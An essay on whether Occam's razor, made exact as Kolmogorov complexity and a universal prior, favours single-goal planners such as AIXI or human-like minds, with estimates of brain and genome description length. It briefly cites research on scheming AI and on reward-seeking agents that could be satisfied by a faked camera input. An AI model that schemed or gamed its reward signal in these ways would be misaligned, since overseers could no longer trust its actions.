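# Whether Occam's razor favours simple or human-like agent architectures

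## What the question asks and how simplicity is measured

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are preferable to more complicated ones. People who apply it to the kinds of mind that are likely to exist reach opposite conclusions. Some hold that simplicity favours a mind with a single goal, because such a mind takes far fewer words to describe than a human one. Others hold that a human-like mind is the simplest to expect, either because a process with a short description, such as natural selection, produces it or because a description of it is already available.

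Two imaginary agents illustrate the disagreement. The simple agent consists of a general planner and one briefly stated goal, such as owning as many gold coins as possible. At each moment the planner predicts the outcome of every available action, scores each outcome only by the number of coins, and takes the action with the highest score. The human-like agent gets hungry and tired, wants its friends to think well of it, winces when it sees somebody hurt, and thinks with a limited memory and a stock of rules of thumb. Its drives conflict, and which one it acts on depends on its mood and company. An agent's architecture is the organisation of parts (perception, memory, planning, drives) by which it turns what it observes into what it does.

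### What "favours" can mean

The claim that the razor favours one architecture can be a claim about which kind of mind best explains a creature's observed behaviour. Comparative psychologists have argued over such questions for more than a century, and the philosopher Elliott Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes a case that is still open. Experimenters took food away whenever they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees adapted by reaching in ways the experimenters could not see. The chimpanzees may form beliefs about what the experimenter sees, which would be a form of mind reading, or they may only have learned to respond to the experimenter's behaviour. Both sides of the debate appeal to parsimony. Sceptics about mind reading argue that the data do not require a second ability, since everyone grants that chimpanzees can represent behaviour. Defenders answer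 that the sceptics need a new ad hoc story for each experiment, whereas one hypothesis about mind reading covers them all.

Sober also distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the razor, and the difference matters for any argument that an agent lacks some faculty. If hypothesis A is enough to explain what happened, the weaker "razor of silence" means we should not assert a further claim B, while the stronger "razor of denial" means we should assert that B is false. For example, if a planner with one goal is enough to explain everything an agent has done so far, an observer using the razor of silence can say nothing about whether the agent feels empathy, but would need a further argument to conclude that it feels none.

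A different claim is about probability before any evidence. Someone wondering what minds might exist on a distant planet, or among possible minds in general, has no observed behaviour to fit. They need a probability distribution over minds, and simplicity looks like a natural basis for one.

Another question is which mind a particular process will produce. The process might be natural selection in a given environment, a team of engineers working to a specification, or the training of a neural network. This is a causal question, and simplicity bears on it only if the process has a simplicity bias, a tendency to find some solutions more often than others because they are simpler in a stated sense. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments to their parameters, has such a bias,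 and he treats the question as partly empirical. A process can also lack the bias. For example, engineers who want a companion robot may give it human drives no matter how many lines of code the drives take.

An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others without extra premises. A human-like mind could be improbable before any evidence, yet be the best explanation of a creature that behaves like a human and the near-certain product of engineers who set out to build one.

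### Complexity as program length

The standard way to make "simple" exact is to count the length of a computer program. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, set out the theory that grew from it. Fix a universal programming language, one that can express any computation, and call the machine that runs it the reference machine $U$. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that prints $x$ and halts:

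$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A short program can produce a string of a million ones by printing "1" in a loop. The loop has a fixed size whatever the count, and the number one million takes 20 bits to write, so $K$ is about 20 bits plus a small constant. For the record of a million fair coin flips, almost certainly no program does much better than containing the whole record and printing it, so $K$ is about a million bits. The proof is by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be compressed by more than $k$ bits. The chance that the coin flips compress by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million.

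Something can look complex and still have a low $K$. The first million binary digits of π look random, yet a short program computes them. In principle, a creature whose behaviour looks endlessly intricate might also run on a few lines of code. $K$ counts only the length of a program, so one that runs for a trillion years is treated the same as an equally short one that finishes at once. Other measures also count running time.

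No program can compute $K$ for every string. Suppose one could. Then a second program could take any number $m$, search for the first string whose complexity is at least $m$, and print it. The second program and $m$ together take roughly $2\log m$ bits plus a constant. For large $m$ this is far below $m$, so the string would have a description shorter than its complexity, which is a contradiction. For a particular object, people can establish an upper bound. A working program of 5,000 bits shows that $K$ is at most 5,000, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists. Figures for the complexity of a mind are therefore upper bounds or estimates.

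The definition of complexity for strings can be extended to an agent's behaviour. Grünwald and Vitányi define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes its value, to any requested precision, for every input. An agent's complete rule of behaviour is a function of this kind.

Often part of the description is already available. The conditional complexity $K(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. Let $y$ be the million coin flips and $x$ the same record with heads and tails swapped. Each has a complexity of about a million bits, but $K(x|y)$ is tiny because the program only has to invert every bit. Grünwald and Vitányi use the example of a random number and its triple. They also state that the complexity of two objects together equals, up to a constant, the complexity of one plus the complexity of the other conditional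 on the shortest program for the first.

How simple a mind is depends heavily on what its description may take for granted, so a claim of simplicity is incomplete unless it states those assumptions. A human-like agent may need an enormous program if it is specified from scratch, but only a modest one if a full description of a human being is already available. Carlsmith applies the same idea to goals. A system with a good model of the world already represents concepts such as honesty, so the relevant complexity of making honesty its goal is only the small amount of extra description needed to point to that concept.

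### From lengths to odds

A universal prior turns lengths into probabilities. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, halve the weight of an object for every additional bit in its shortest program, on the ground that each bit has two possible states. The weight is then

$$2^{-K(x)}$$

One can picture a machine whose input tape somebody fills by tossing a coin: the chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of length $K$ is $2^{-K}$. (The programs mark their own end, so that none is the beginning of another. This keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.)

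Under this prior, the odds between two objects depend only on the difference between their description lengths. Each extra bit halves the odds of the longer one, so a ten-bit difference favours the shorter by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to 1, and a twenty-bit difference by about a million to 1. Ten bits is little more than one typed character in the common eight-bit code, so even a slightly longer description starts at a large disadvantage. Evidence can offset this disadvantage at the same rate, so an observation about 1,000 times more probable under the longer hypothesis cancels a ten-bit difference.

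Those odds compare single objects. If one design has a shortest program of 500 bits and another design has 1,024 variants at 510 bits each, the variants together are as probable as the single shorter design. There are many ways to be human-like and many possible single goals, so working out which class of mind is more probable requires counting the members of each class as well as measuring the shortest one.

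The word "universal" refers to a theorem. As *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states it, $2^{-K}$ dominates every computable probability distribution up to a multiplicative constant. For any distribution $p$ that a program can calculate, there is a fixed fraction $c > 0$, dependent on $p$, such that

$$2^{-K(m)} \ge c \cdot p(m) \quad \text{for every } m$$

A forecaster who starts from the universal prior therefore gives every outcome at least that fixed fraction of the probability that a computable rival gives it. This limits how much worse the forecaster can do than the rival, but it does not show that the world or the minds in it have short descriptions.

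The universal prior is meant for someone who does not know what process produced the data. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) presents as a paradox the fact that 100 heads in 100 fair tosses are as probable as any other particular sequence. Under the universal prior, the run of heads is enormously more probable than a typical jumbled sequence. The two statements are compatible, because anyone who knows that a fair coin produced the sequence should use the coin's probabilities instead of the prior. Likewise, an engineer's knowledge of how a training process works is a better basis for predicting its product than $2^{-K}$.

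All these lengths depend on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages with complexities $K_1$ and $K_2$ there is a constant $C$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

and $C$ depends on the languages but not on $x$. The proof is short. Let one language be LISP and the other Java. Somebody can write, once and for all, a LISP program that translates and runs Java programs. Put it in front of the shortest Java program for $x$ and the result is a LISP program for $x$, longer by the fixed size of the translator. The same works in the other direction.

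The gap in complexity between the million ones and the million coin flips is too large for any translator of ordinary size to close. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a ten-bit gap will survive a change of language, and if the complexities of two minds differ by less than $C$, the simpler mind in one language may be the more complex one in another. Grünwald and Vitányi write that the theory makes meaningful statements about strings of growing length, but that saying one particular object has a complexity of exactly so many bits is "not very meaningful".

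### When "simple" only means "probable"

Carlsmith warns against using "simpler" in a way that makes Occam's razor true by definition. Suppose a town has a thousand people, all equally likely to have committed a murder. "The murderer is a man" starts with a probability of about one half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" starts much lower and takes more bits. If the first hypothesis is called simpler for this reason, "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. He understands Occam's razor as the substantive claim that, given some independent notion of simplicity, simpler hypotheses are more likely before the evidence comes in.

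Probability and simplicity are easy to confuse because each can be converted into the other. For any probability distribution, there is a code that gives each outcome $x$ a description of $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, rounded up. Someone who thinks that half of all minds are human-like can therefore construct a code in which "human-like" has a one-bit description and call human-like minds simple, but this only restates the original opinion. Someone else might say that a human-like mind is the simplest thing to expect because every highly intelligent mind we have met is human. That may be a reasonable induction from a small sample, but it doesn't depend on description length. Neither does the argument that single-goal agents are simple because so many different goals would do. It relies on the number of possible agents and doesn't show that any one of them has a short program.

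### A rule about hypotheses

Even with an independent measure of simplicity, the razor ranks hypotheses rather than the agents they describe. Suppose someone hears footsteps upstairs and concludes that a person is walking around. The hypothesis is short and very likely true, but the person it describes is one of the most complicated objects known. The hypothesis can be short because the listener already has the concept of a person and knows that houses tend to contain people.

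The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry draws a related distinction between elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, and parsimony, the number of kinds of thing the theory postulates. It notes that the two typically conflict. Astronomers who postulated Neptune, for example, added a planet but kept the laws of celestial mechanics simple. Similarly, a theory with short laws and a long history may describe a world with very complicated inhabitants.

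Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor to the environments an agent might face, giving each a weight of $2^{-K}$, because environments correspond to the agent's hypotheses about its situation. They don't apply it to solutions. In their example, an environment has intricate structure but always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. A correct hypothesis about this environment is complex, but the best course of action can be to do nothing. An agent is a solution in this sense, so their formalism doesn't favour short agents.

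Carlsmith gives another reason why Occam's razor may not apply to goals in particular. A learner that prefers simple patterns may do well because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. But, some forms of moral realism aside, there is no true goal for a learner's goal to match, so this explanation for preferring simplicity does not readily extend to the goals it learns.

Grünwald and Vitányi defend Occam's razor as a strategy, which they distinguish from the belief that the true state of the world probably has a short description. With little data, they argue, it is wise to prefer simple models even if a very complex process generated the data. Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) goes further and argues that prediction with a universal prior does not justify the razor at all, because what passes for simplicity there is really an assumption of effectiveness,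 roughly that computable methods suffice. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *Occam's Razor* (2016), thinks experience flatly contradicts the hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true, though he is sympathetic to the idea that starting from the simplest theory leads to the truth faster. On any of these views, the razor's success in science is not enough to show that a mind with a short program probably exists.

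A simple hypothesis implies a simple mind when the hypothesis has to describe the mind in full, because a mind that takes longer to describe then needs a longer hypothesis. If the hypothesis can instead specify a process that produces the mind, or refer to an existing example, its length can differ widely from the length of the mind's full description.

### Policy, program and process

Measuring an agent's simplicity also requires defining what counts as the agent. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. This function is the agent's policy. They leave open how the agent arrives at those probabilities, which could be through an algorithm or a human pushing buttons.

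One of their examples shows that programs with different architectures can have the same policy complexity. Someone repeatedly tosses two fair coins, and before each toss the agent guesses how many heads will come up and earns a reward if it is right. Guessing "one" every time is a good policy. One program for this policy contains a single instruction to answer "one". Another could model the two coins, calculate that zero, one and two heads have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and then give the most likely answer. The two programs act identically after every possible history, so they have the same policy, and its complexity is tiny. But the programs differ in length, and only the second contains anything like a planner.

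For a trained neural network, even the length of the program is ambiguous. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python from the number of parameters the network uses to encode that algorithm. He prefers the second measure for questions about training, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

The process that produces the program can be much shorter than the program looks. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $q$ for a program that implements it, and $s$ for a process, itself written as a program, that has $q$ somewhere in its output. Then

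$$K(\pi) \le K(q) + c_1, \qquad K(q) \le \ell(s) + a + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The left-hand inequality holds because anyone who can print $q$ can also run it. The term $a$ on the right is the address, the number of bits needed to pick $q$ out of everything else that $s$ produces.

A short process doesn't show that a mind is simple unless the address is counted too. A program of a few lines can print every finite string of bits in order, so its output includes the code of every mind that a computer could run. But specifying where a given mind appears takes about as many bits as its code contains. Natural selection produces a much narrower range of results, and its address for human beings might be much shorter than a description of a human being from scratch. But mutations and accidents also shaped the result, and the ones that mattered add to $a$ unless a short program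 generates them too.

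## The argument that agents with one simple goal are simpler

The case for the simple agent compares complete descriptions that take nothing about human beings for granted. It has four steps:

1. A planner that can pursue goals in general has a short definition.
2. Adding a goal to the planner takes few bits.
3. Human faculties are many and particular, and a description of a human-like agent has to specify each of them.
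4. So the human-like agent has the longer description, and under a universal prior it is the less probable of the two.

In symbols, let $p$ be the planner, $g$ the goal and $h$ the human-like agent. Joining a program for $p$ to a program for $g$ takes a fixed number of bits $c$, so

$$K(\text{simple agent}) \le K(p) + K(g) + c$$

The argument succeeds if the right-hand side is smaller than $K(h)$. If the right-hand side were 10,000 bits, for example, and $K(h)$ were a million, a universal prior would favour the simple agent by at least $2^{990{,}000}$ to 1. Writing down a short planner with a short goal is enough to show that the simple agent is short. Showing that the human-like agent is long requires a lower bound on $K(h)$, and a long program for that agent gives only an upper bound.

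### A planner in one line

The usual evidence that a planner can be short is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines it in a single equation. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. This goes on until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's life. Write $e_i$ for the percept in cycle $i$ (the observation and reward together), and $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for all the actions and percepts of a lifetime. The agent's action in cycle $k$ is

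$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big( \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. Given the agent's actions, the machine $U$ runs $q$ and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program that reproduces the agent's whole experience so far together with one imagined future. Each program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs count for more. The sum in brackets adds up the rewards in the imagined future. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent planning, in which the agent picks the best action, averages over what the environment might return, picks the best next action in each case, and so on to the end of its life. The $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan.

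Suppose the agent has several cycles left and only two programs still match its experience. A ten-bit program outputs a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the left button, and a thirteen-bit program outputs 1 whenever it presses the right. The ten-bit program has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight, so the agent presses left. If no reward comes, the ten-bit program no longer matches the history and drops out of the sum, and the agent presses right from then on.

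To apply Hutter's equation, someone has to choose only the possible actions and percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$. The equation has no terms for hunger, shame or friendship. Hutter sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour should not have a simple description, though he expects a model of human intelligence to be messy. He compares ideal rational behaviour to the map $z \to z^2 + c$, a simple formula that generates endlessly detailed fractals.

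A planner might develop some capacities that look like separate faculties without anything being added to its design that would make it more complex. AIXI has no module for logic, for example, but Hutter thinks it would learn to reason logically if this helped it collect reward. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point about curiosity. An agent that only wanted paperclips would still study electromagnetism if it understood that the knowledge would help it make more of them. But Hutter says that most of his claims about emergent traits still need proof, and he leaves open whether AIXI would need an extra reward for curiosity or an innate drive to preserve itself.

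### Whether the definition counts as a short program

AIXI is a mathematical definition that no program can implement. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer exposition, describes this as the model's major drawback. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI in its default form is not even limit computable, which means that no program can reach its choices through provisional answers that eventually become correct. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and such ties are hard to detect. This matters for the simplicity argument because an agent that no program implements has no finite $K$, however short its defining equation.

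Giving the agent a fixed lifetime formally removes the problem. Leike and Hutter point out that only finitely many policies differ over the first $m$ cycles, so a finite number of bits can encode the best one, though the encoding need not be short. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are more than $10^{30}$ histories of fifty cycles, and an agent that uses a table listing an action for each of them is not simple.

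A better reply is to accept an agent that does almost as well. Let $V$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can get over $m$ cycles, according to AIXI's weighted average, with every reward between 0 and 1. A program can estimate $V$ by running more and more candidate environments for longer and longer, and searching for the best plan against those that have produced output so far. The estimate rises towards $V$, because newly found environments can only add reward, but the program cannot compute how close it is and so when to stop. We can fix this by writing into the program the largest multiple of some small number $\varepsilon$ that lies below $V$, which takes about $\log_2(m/\varepsilon)$ bits. The program stops when its estimate reaches that number, and the plan it has then found is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For a million cycles and an $\varepsilon$ of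 one thousandth, this number takes about 30 bits.

A short program for a nearly optimal planner therefore exists, even though nobody could work out the right 30 bits. It would also take an extremely long time to run, which $K$ does not measure. Cruder approximations work on a small scale. Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

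A "nearly optimal" planner can still fail in many environments, though. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, even AIXI is optimal only on average under the universal prior and does not get the highest possible reward in every environment. Programs that can actually be run face a stricter limit. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it cannot predict at all. One way to build such a sequence is to run the predictor and always output the opposite of its guess. The program for this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits must itself be about $n$ bits long. The same limit applies to the nearly optimal planner, since it can neglect any environment whose weight is too small to lower its average reward by $\varepsilon$.

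A more general agent therefore takes more bits to specify. But this applies to any computable mind, including a human-like one if brains are computable, so the limit makes the planner longer without making the human-like architecture any shorter.

More awkwardly, AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. It exchanges actions and percepts with its environment but does not treat its own machinery as part of that environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes on the risks of AI, says in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that AIXI cannot recognise itself in a mirror, and suggests that it may not count as a mind. A planner made of matter may need a longer definition that covers its own place in the world. Arbital describes work on agents that can reason about themselves and says that all the specifications so far leave the choice of goal free, but does not give their length.

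### Adding a goal

If an agent consists of a planner and a separate statement of what to plan for, its goal can change while the planner stays the same. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses this to defend the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for an AI whose designer has written in a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, because the designer could substitute any other utility function and the AI would plan, analyse data and calculate expected results as before. The length of the planner's description, $K(p)$, stays fixed, and a new goal adds only the length of its own description. Armstrong adds that many designs, including neural networks and humans, have no separate utility function, but this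 doesn't matter for the simple agent, which has one by definition.

Bostrom also says it would be easier to create an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of π, than one with human-like values and dispositions. This is a claim about engineering, and ease of building is only a rough guide to description length, because engineers may find it easier to copy something long than to invent something short.

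AIXI is a poor example of a planner that accepts any goal. In 2012 Armstrong posted a draft of his paper for comments, also titled *General purpose intelligence*, which said that AIXI works for any utility function plugged into it. A commenter objected that AIXI "can maximize only a sensory reward channel". The agent receives the reward together with its observations, and the programs $q$ only have to reproduce the right observations and rewards. One program might do this by simulating atoms and another by simulating something without atoms. Nothing in the equation identifies the part of a program that corresponds to a gold coin. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction, and the published paper refers to agents that maximise a reward signal.

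An agent that wants gold coins therefore needs, besides AIXI and the words "gold coins", a rule for finding the coins in any model of the world that it might come to believe. Without this rule, a designer could reward the agent whenever a camera registers a coin, but a photograph of a coin held up to the camera would earn the same reward. Arbital accepts that it would also not be easy to make AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, care about creating diamonds in its environment.

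In the published version, Armstrong pairs any measurable goal with a reward signal, and says in a footnote that he is ignoring the problem of how to measure the goal. This keeps the description of the agent short by moving part of it outside the agent. If a person watches the coins and presses a reward button, the person supplies the concept of a coin, so a full description of the arrangement has to include whatever the person uses to recognise one.

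*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's special reward channel with a utility function, which can be any continuous function of the agent's history of actions and percepts. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that receives a utility of $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button in cycle $t$ always does better by waiting one more cycle. Many continuous utility functions are very short, such as one that scores how often the camera's first pixel is white and gives later cycles less weight. But they are still functions of what the agent senses and does, so a utility function about coins needs a rule for recognising coins from percepts.

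A defender of the simple agent could say that the agent wants only reward, not coins. That goal is already in the equation, so it adds no complexity. The simplicity argument would then favour agents that care about their own inputs over agents that care about things in the world, which is a much narrower conclusion than people usually draw. Arbital reports a related doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Although it is not his leading hypothesis, he gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable in powerful agents, perhaps because retraining can adequately supervise only direct functions of sense data.

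Goals about the agent's own output also have short descriptions, but an agent may not need to plan to achieve them. If an agent's utility function counts the correct digits of π that it prints, and nothing can interrupt it, its best policy is to print them. A few lines of code can do that without predicting anything. An agent with one of the very shortest goals may therefore hardly count as a mind.

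### Thor and paperclips

Yudkowsky (2006) calls intelligence "complexity that we take for granted." People recognise anger in one another so easily that they overlook how much machinery it requires. His example is the Norse explanation of lightning, in which Thor was angry and threw a bolt from the sky. This sounds simple, but Thor has thoughts and emotions, and the human brain, the known example of something that has them, is extraordinarily complex. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, are far simpler than a brain, even though they take much longer to explain.

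He applies the same idea to artificial minds. In the film *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith is cool and unemotional. When stress makes him lose control, his face shows disgust as a human face would. Humans everywhere share that expression because natural selection gave them the same machinery. A mind with a different origin would have it only if something in that origin produced it, and the same is true of joy, friendship and lust. On this view, each of these makes the description of a mind longer.

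The thunder-god argument only partly supports the case for the simple agent. It compares a mind with a set of physical laws, whereas the dispute about architectures is over which kind of mind is simpler. Thor would be a bad explanation of lightning even if he were a planner with one goal. Yudkowsky also mentions the millions of years that evolution took to produce the brain, but this is a running time, which $K$ ignores, so it does not prove that the brain's shortest description is long.

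The argument also counts against the simple agent. "Maximise paperclips" is short, like "an angry god", because the listener supplies the rest of the meaning. A program needs a test that picks out paperclips, and the test has to cover cases such as a bent wire that has never held paper, a plastic clip, and a clip too small to see. To agree with human judgement in all such cases, the test would have to include a good deal of information about paper, offices and hands.

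But the agent's goal need not match the human concept of a paperclip. A designer could define a paperclip as a steel wire of a given thickness and shape. The common design has four straight segments and three half-circles, so at ten bits for each length or radius, the shape takes about 70 bits. The designer would still have to define steel and specify how to find it in the agent's model of the world. An agent that filled the universe with these objects would be a planner with one goal, even if people rejected its definition. Most of the hidden description length is in the rule that connects the goal to the world, which AIXI lacks.

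Another reply extends Carlsmith's point about honesty to paperclips. On this view, a planner that has learned about the world needs only a pointer to the concept of a paperclip. But a pointer to friendship or fairness would then be short too, which removes much of the reason for thinking that human values need a long description.

The strongest defence is that human-like agents face the same cost. They want food, friends and safe children, so they too need a way of connecting goals to the world. Let $w$ be the length of that connecting rule and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ the lengths of the separate goals once the rule is available. Then, leaving the rest of each mind aside,

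$$\text{simple agent: } w + g_1 \qquad\qquad \text{human-like agent: } w + g_1 + \dots + g_n$$

The rule $w$ cancels out only if both agents need it, in which case the simple agent is still shorter by the length of the goals it lacks. But if human drives ultimately refer to sensations, such as sweetness and pain, and learning supplies the rest, a human-like agent might not need $w$, while a paperclip maximiser would. The simple agent's advantage would then be smaller, and the human-like agent could be the shorter one if it had few enough drives.

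### Possible minds and probable minds

Yudkowsky's essay on mind design space includes a map that might seem to support the argument for simple agents. All humans fit into a tiny dot on the map, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much from one another. Around the dot are regions for minds that humans might grow into, and beyond them is the much larger space of minds in general. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a human is to a petunia. Any claim that at least one mind has a certain property has two to the trillionth power chances to be true, if it covers all minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less.

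The map of possible minds is a good reason not to expect every mind to resemble a human one, but it does not favour simple agents. If every description of up to a trillion bits counted equally, more than 99.9% of them would be within ten bits of the full trillion, so a mind drawn at random would almost certainly be immensely complicated. A universal prior reverses this result by giving short descriptions more weight. Humans are then penalised for the length of their description, whatever the size of their dot on the map. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* concludes only that one should resist generalising about all minds. Arbital grants that, to a sceptic, the size of the space supports at best an "ultraweak" form of the orthogonality thesis, because the same reasoning would show that some minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

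Armstrong's thesis is likewise about what can exist. He claims that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal, except goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to be workable, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He argues that anyone who denies this for some goal has to believe that a highly motivated human society could not design an efficient agent with that goal, even with a million years and huge resources, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Both claims are hard to believe, so the thesis is plausible. But it gives no probabilities. Armstrong himself expects a specific team to build the first AIs using specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow target in the space of goals.

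The strong form of the thesis in Arbital comes closer to a claim about simplicity. It holds that an agent with a given goal need not be any more complicated or twisted than the goal requires. If aliens offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, and would not need an extra component to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless. If this is right, swapping the goal leaves the length of the planner unchanged, though that does not establish how probable such an agent is.

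AIXI does not establish that simple agents are probable. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as assigning exponentially higher prior probability to simple environments and simple reward functions. These are tasks the agent might face, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments. To conclude that simple agents are probable, one must also apply a universal prior to agents themselves.

Suppose one takes that step. An agent with planner $p$ and goal $g$ then has a weight of about $2^{-K(p)-K(g)}$. Since the weights $2^{-K(g)}$ of all possible goals add up to at most 1, the whole class of agents with that planner weighs at most about $2^{-K(p)}$. The same reasoning applies to human-like agents. If $s$ is everything they have in common, and individual differences take the place of goals, the class weighs at most about $2^{-K(s)}$. As long as both classes come reasonably close to these limits,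 the odds in favour of planners are roughly

$$2^{K(s) - K(p)}$$

where $p$ now includes whatever the planner needs to connect its goals to the world. Swapping coins for paperclips hardly affects these odds, and neither do the quirks of any one person. They depend on how many bits it takes to describe what all human-like minds share.

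## How long a description of a human-like mind has to be

Estimates of how long a description of a human mind has to be range from several quadrillion bits down to about a thousand. They differ mainly because people choose to describe different things, not because they disagree about how brains work. Some describe the wiring of one adult's brain, others the inherited instructions for building a brain, and others the laws of a universe in which brains appear.

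The odds between architectures depend on what all human-like minds share, and none of these descriptions covers exactly that. A description of an adult's wiring, for instance, also includes things that person has learned, such as the layout of their kitchen.

### Every connection in one adult brain

The most direct description is a copy. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) treats a person's policy as an encoding of the state of their brain, detailed enough to represent the strategy the brain uses. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimates how many bits it would take just to list the connections. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, and each has more than a thousand synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. That makes about $10^{14}$ connections. For each of them, the list has to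 name the neuron at the far end, and picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. The total is

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

or roughly 460 terabytes. This covers only which neurons are connected. Zador would add a few bits per synapse for the strength of each connection, though synapses are noisy and may not need precise values. *Lost in translation* cites a lower estimate of about $10^{14}$ bits, which allows one bit per synapse, and considers that assumption implausible.

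Zador's list is easy to shorten. Ignoring the order of each neuron's thousand targets, which doesn't matter, saves about 8.5 bits per connection and reduces the total to $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ bits. If a neuron's targets all lay among its nearest million neighbours, 20 bits would be enough to name each one. Zador's figure is therefore the length of one description of the brain, and the brain's Kolmogorov complexity could be far lower. A working program would also need rules for how neurons respond to signals and how synapses change, but the same few rules would apply to billions of cells.

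The bigger problem is that the list describes one person. A native Finnish speaker and a native Portuguese speaker must differ in a vast number of synapses, yet they have the same architecture. Counting all those synapses as part of the human-like design is like counting a record of every game a chess program has played as part of the program.

### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6.2 billion bits (775 megabytes). Zador's list of connections is about 600,000 times as long, so the genome could not contain it even if every base pair specified wiring.

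A small animal's genome could list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold up to 200 million bits. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring instead. One of his examples is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, a single sentence that describes a grid of any size.

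Rules can encode quite specific habits. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador reports that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

The genome is also closer than the connection list to what human-like minds have in common. *Lost in translation* points out that people can share a brain architecture only to the extent that their genes, environment and the interaction between the two specify it identically. Since environments vary, genes must account for most of what people share. But the length of a genome is a poor measure of the mind that grows from it. The marbled lungfish, for example, has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours.

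### Kurzweil against Myers

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than people think, as Ganapati reports in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, or about 800 million bytes, which Kurzweil said lossless compression would reduce to about 50 million. He attributed about half of that to the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he had put the figure at twelve million bytes.

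The compression is the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument. Compressing 800 million bytes to 50 million without loss would mean being able to restore every letter of the sequence from a file one sixteenth the size. Someone describing a mind could also leave out any DNA that does nothing, but they would need to know which stretches those are. The argument doesn't need this step, because even the uncompressed genome is tiny compared with a list of the brain's connections.

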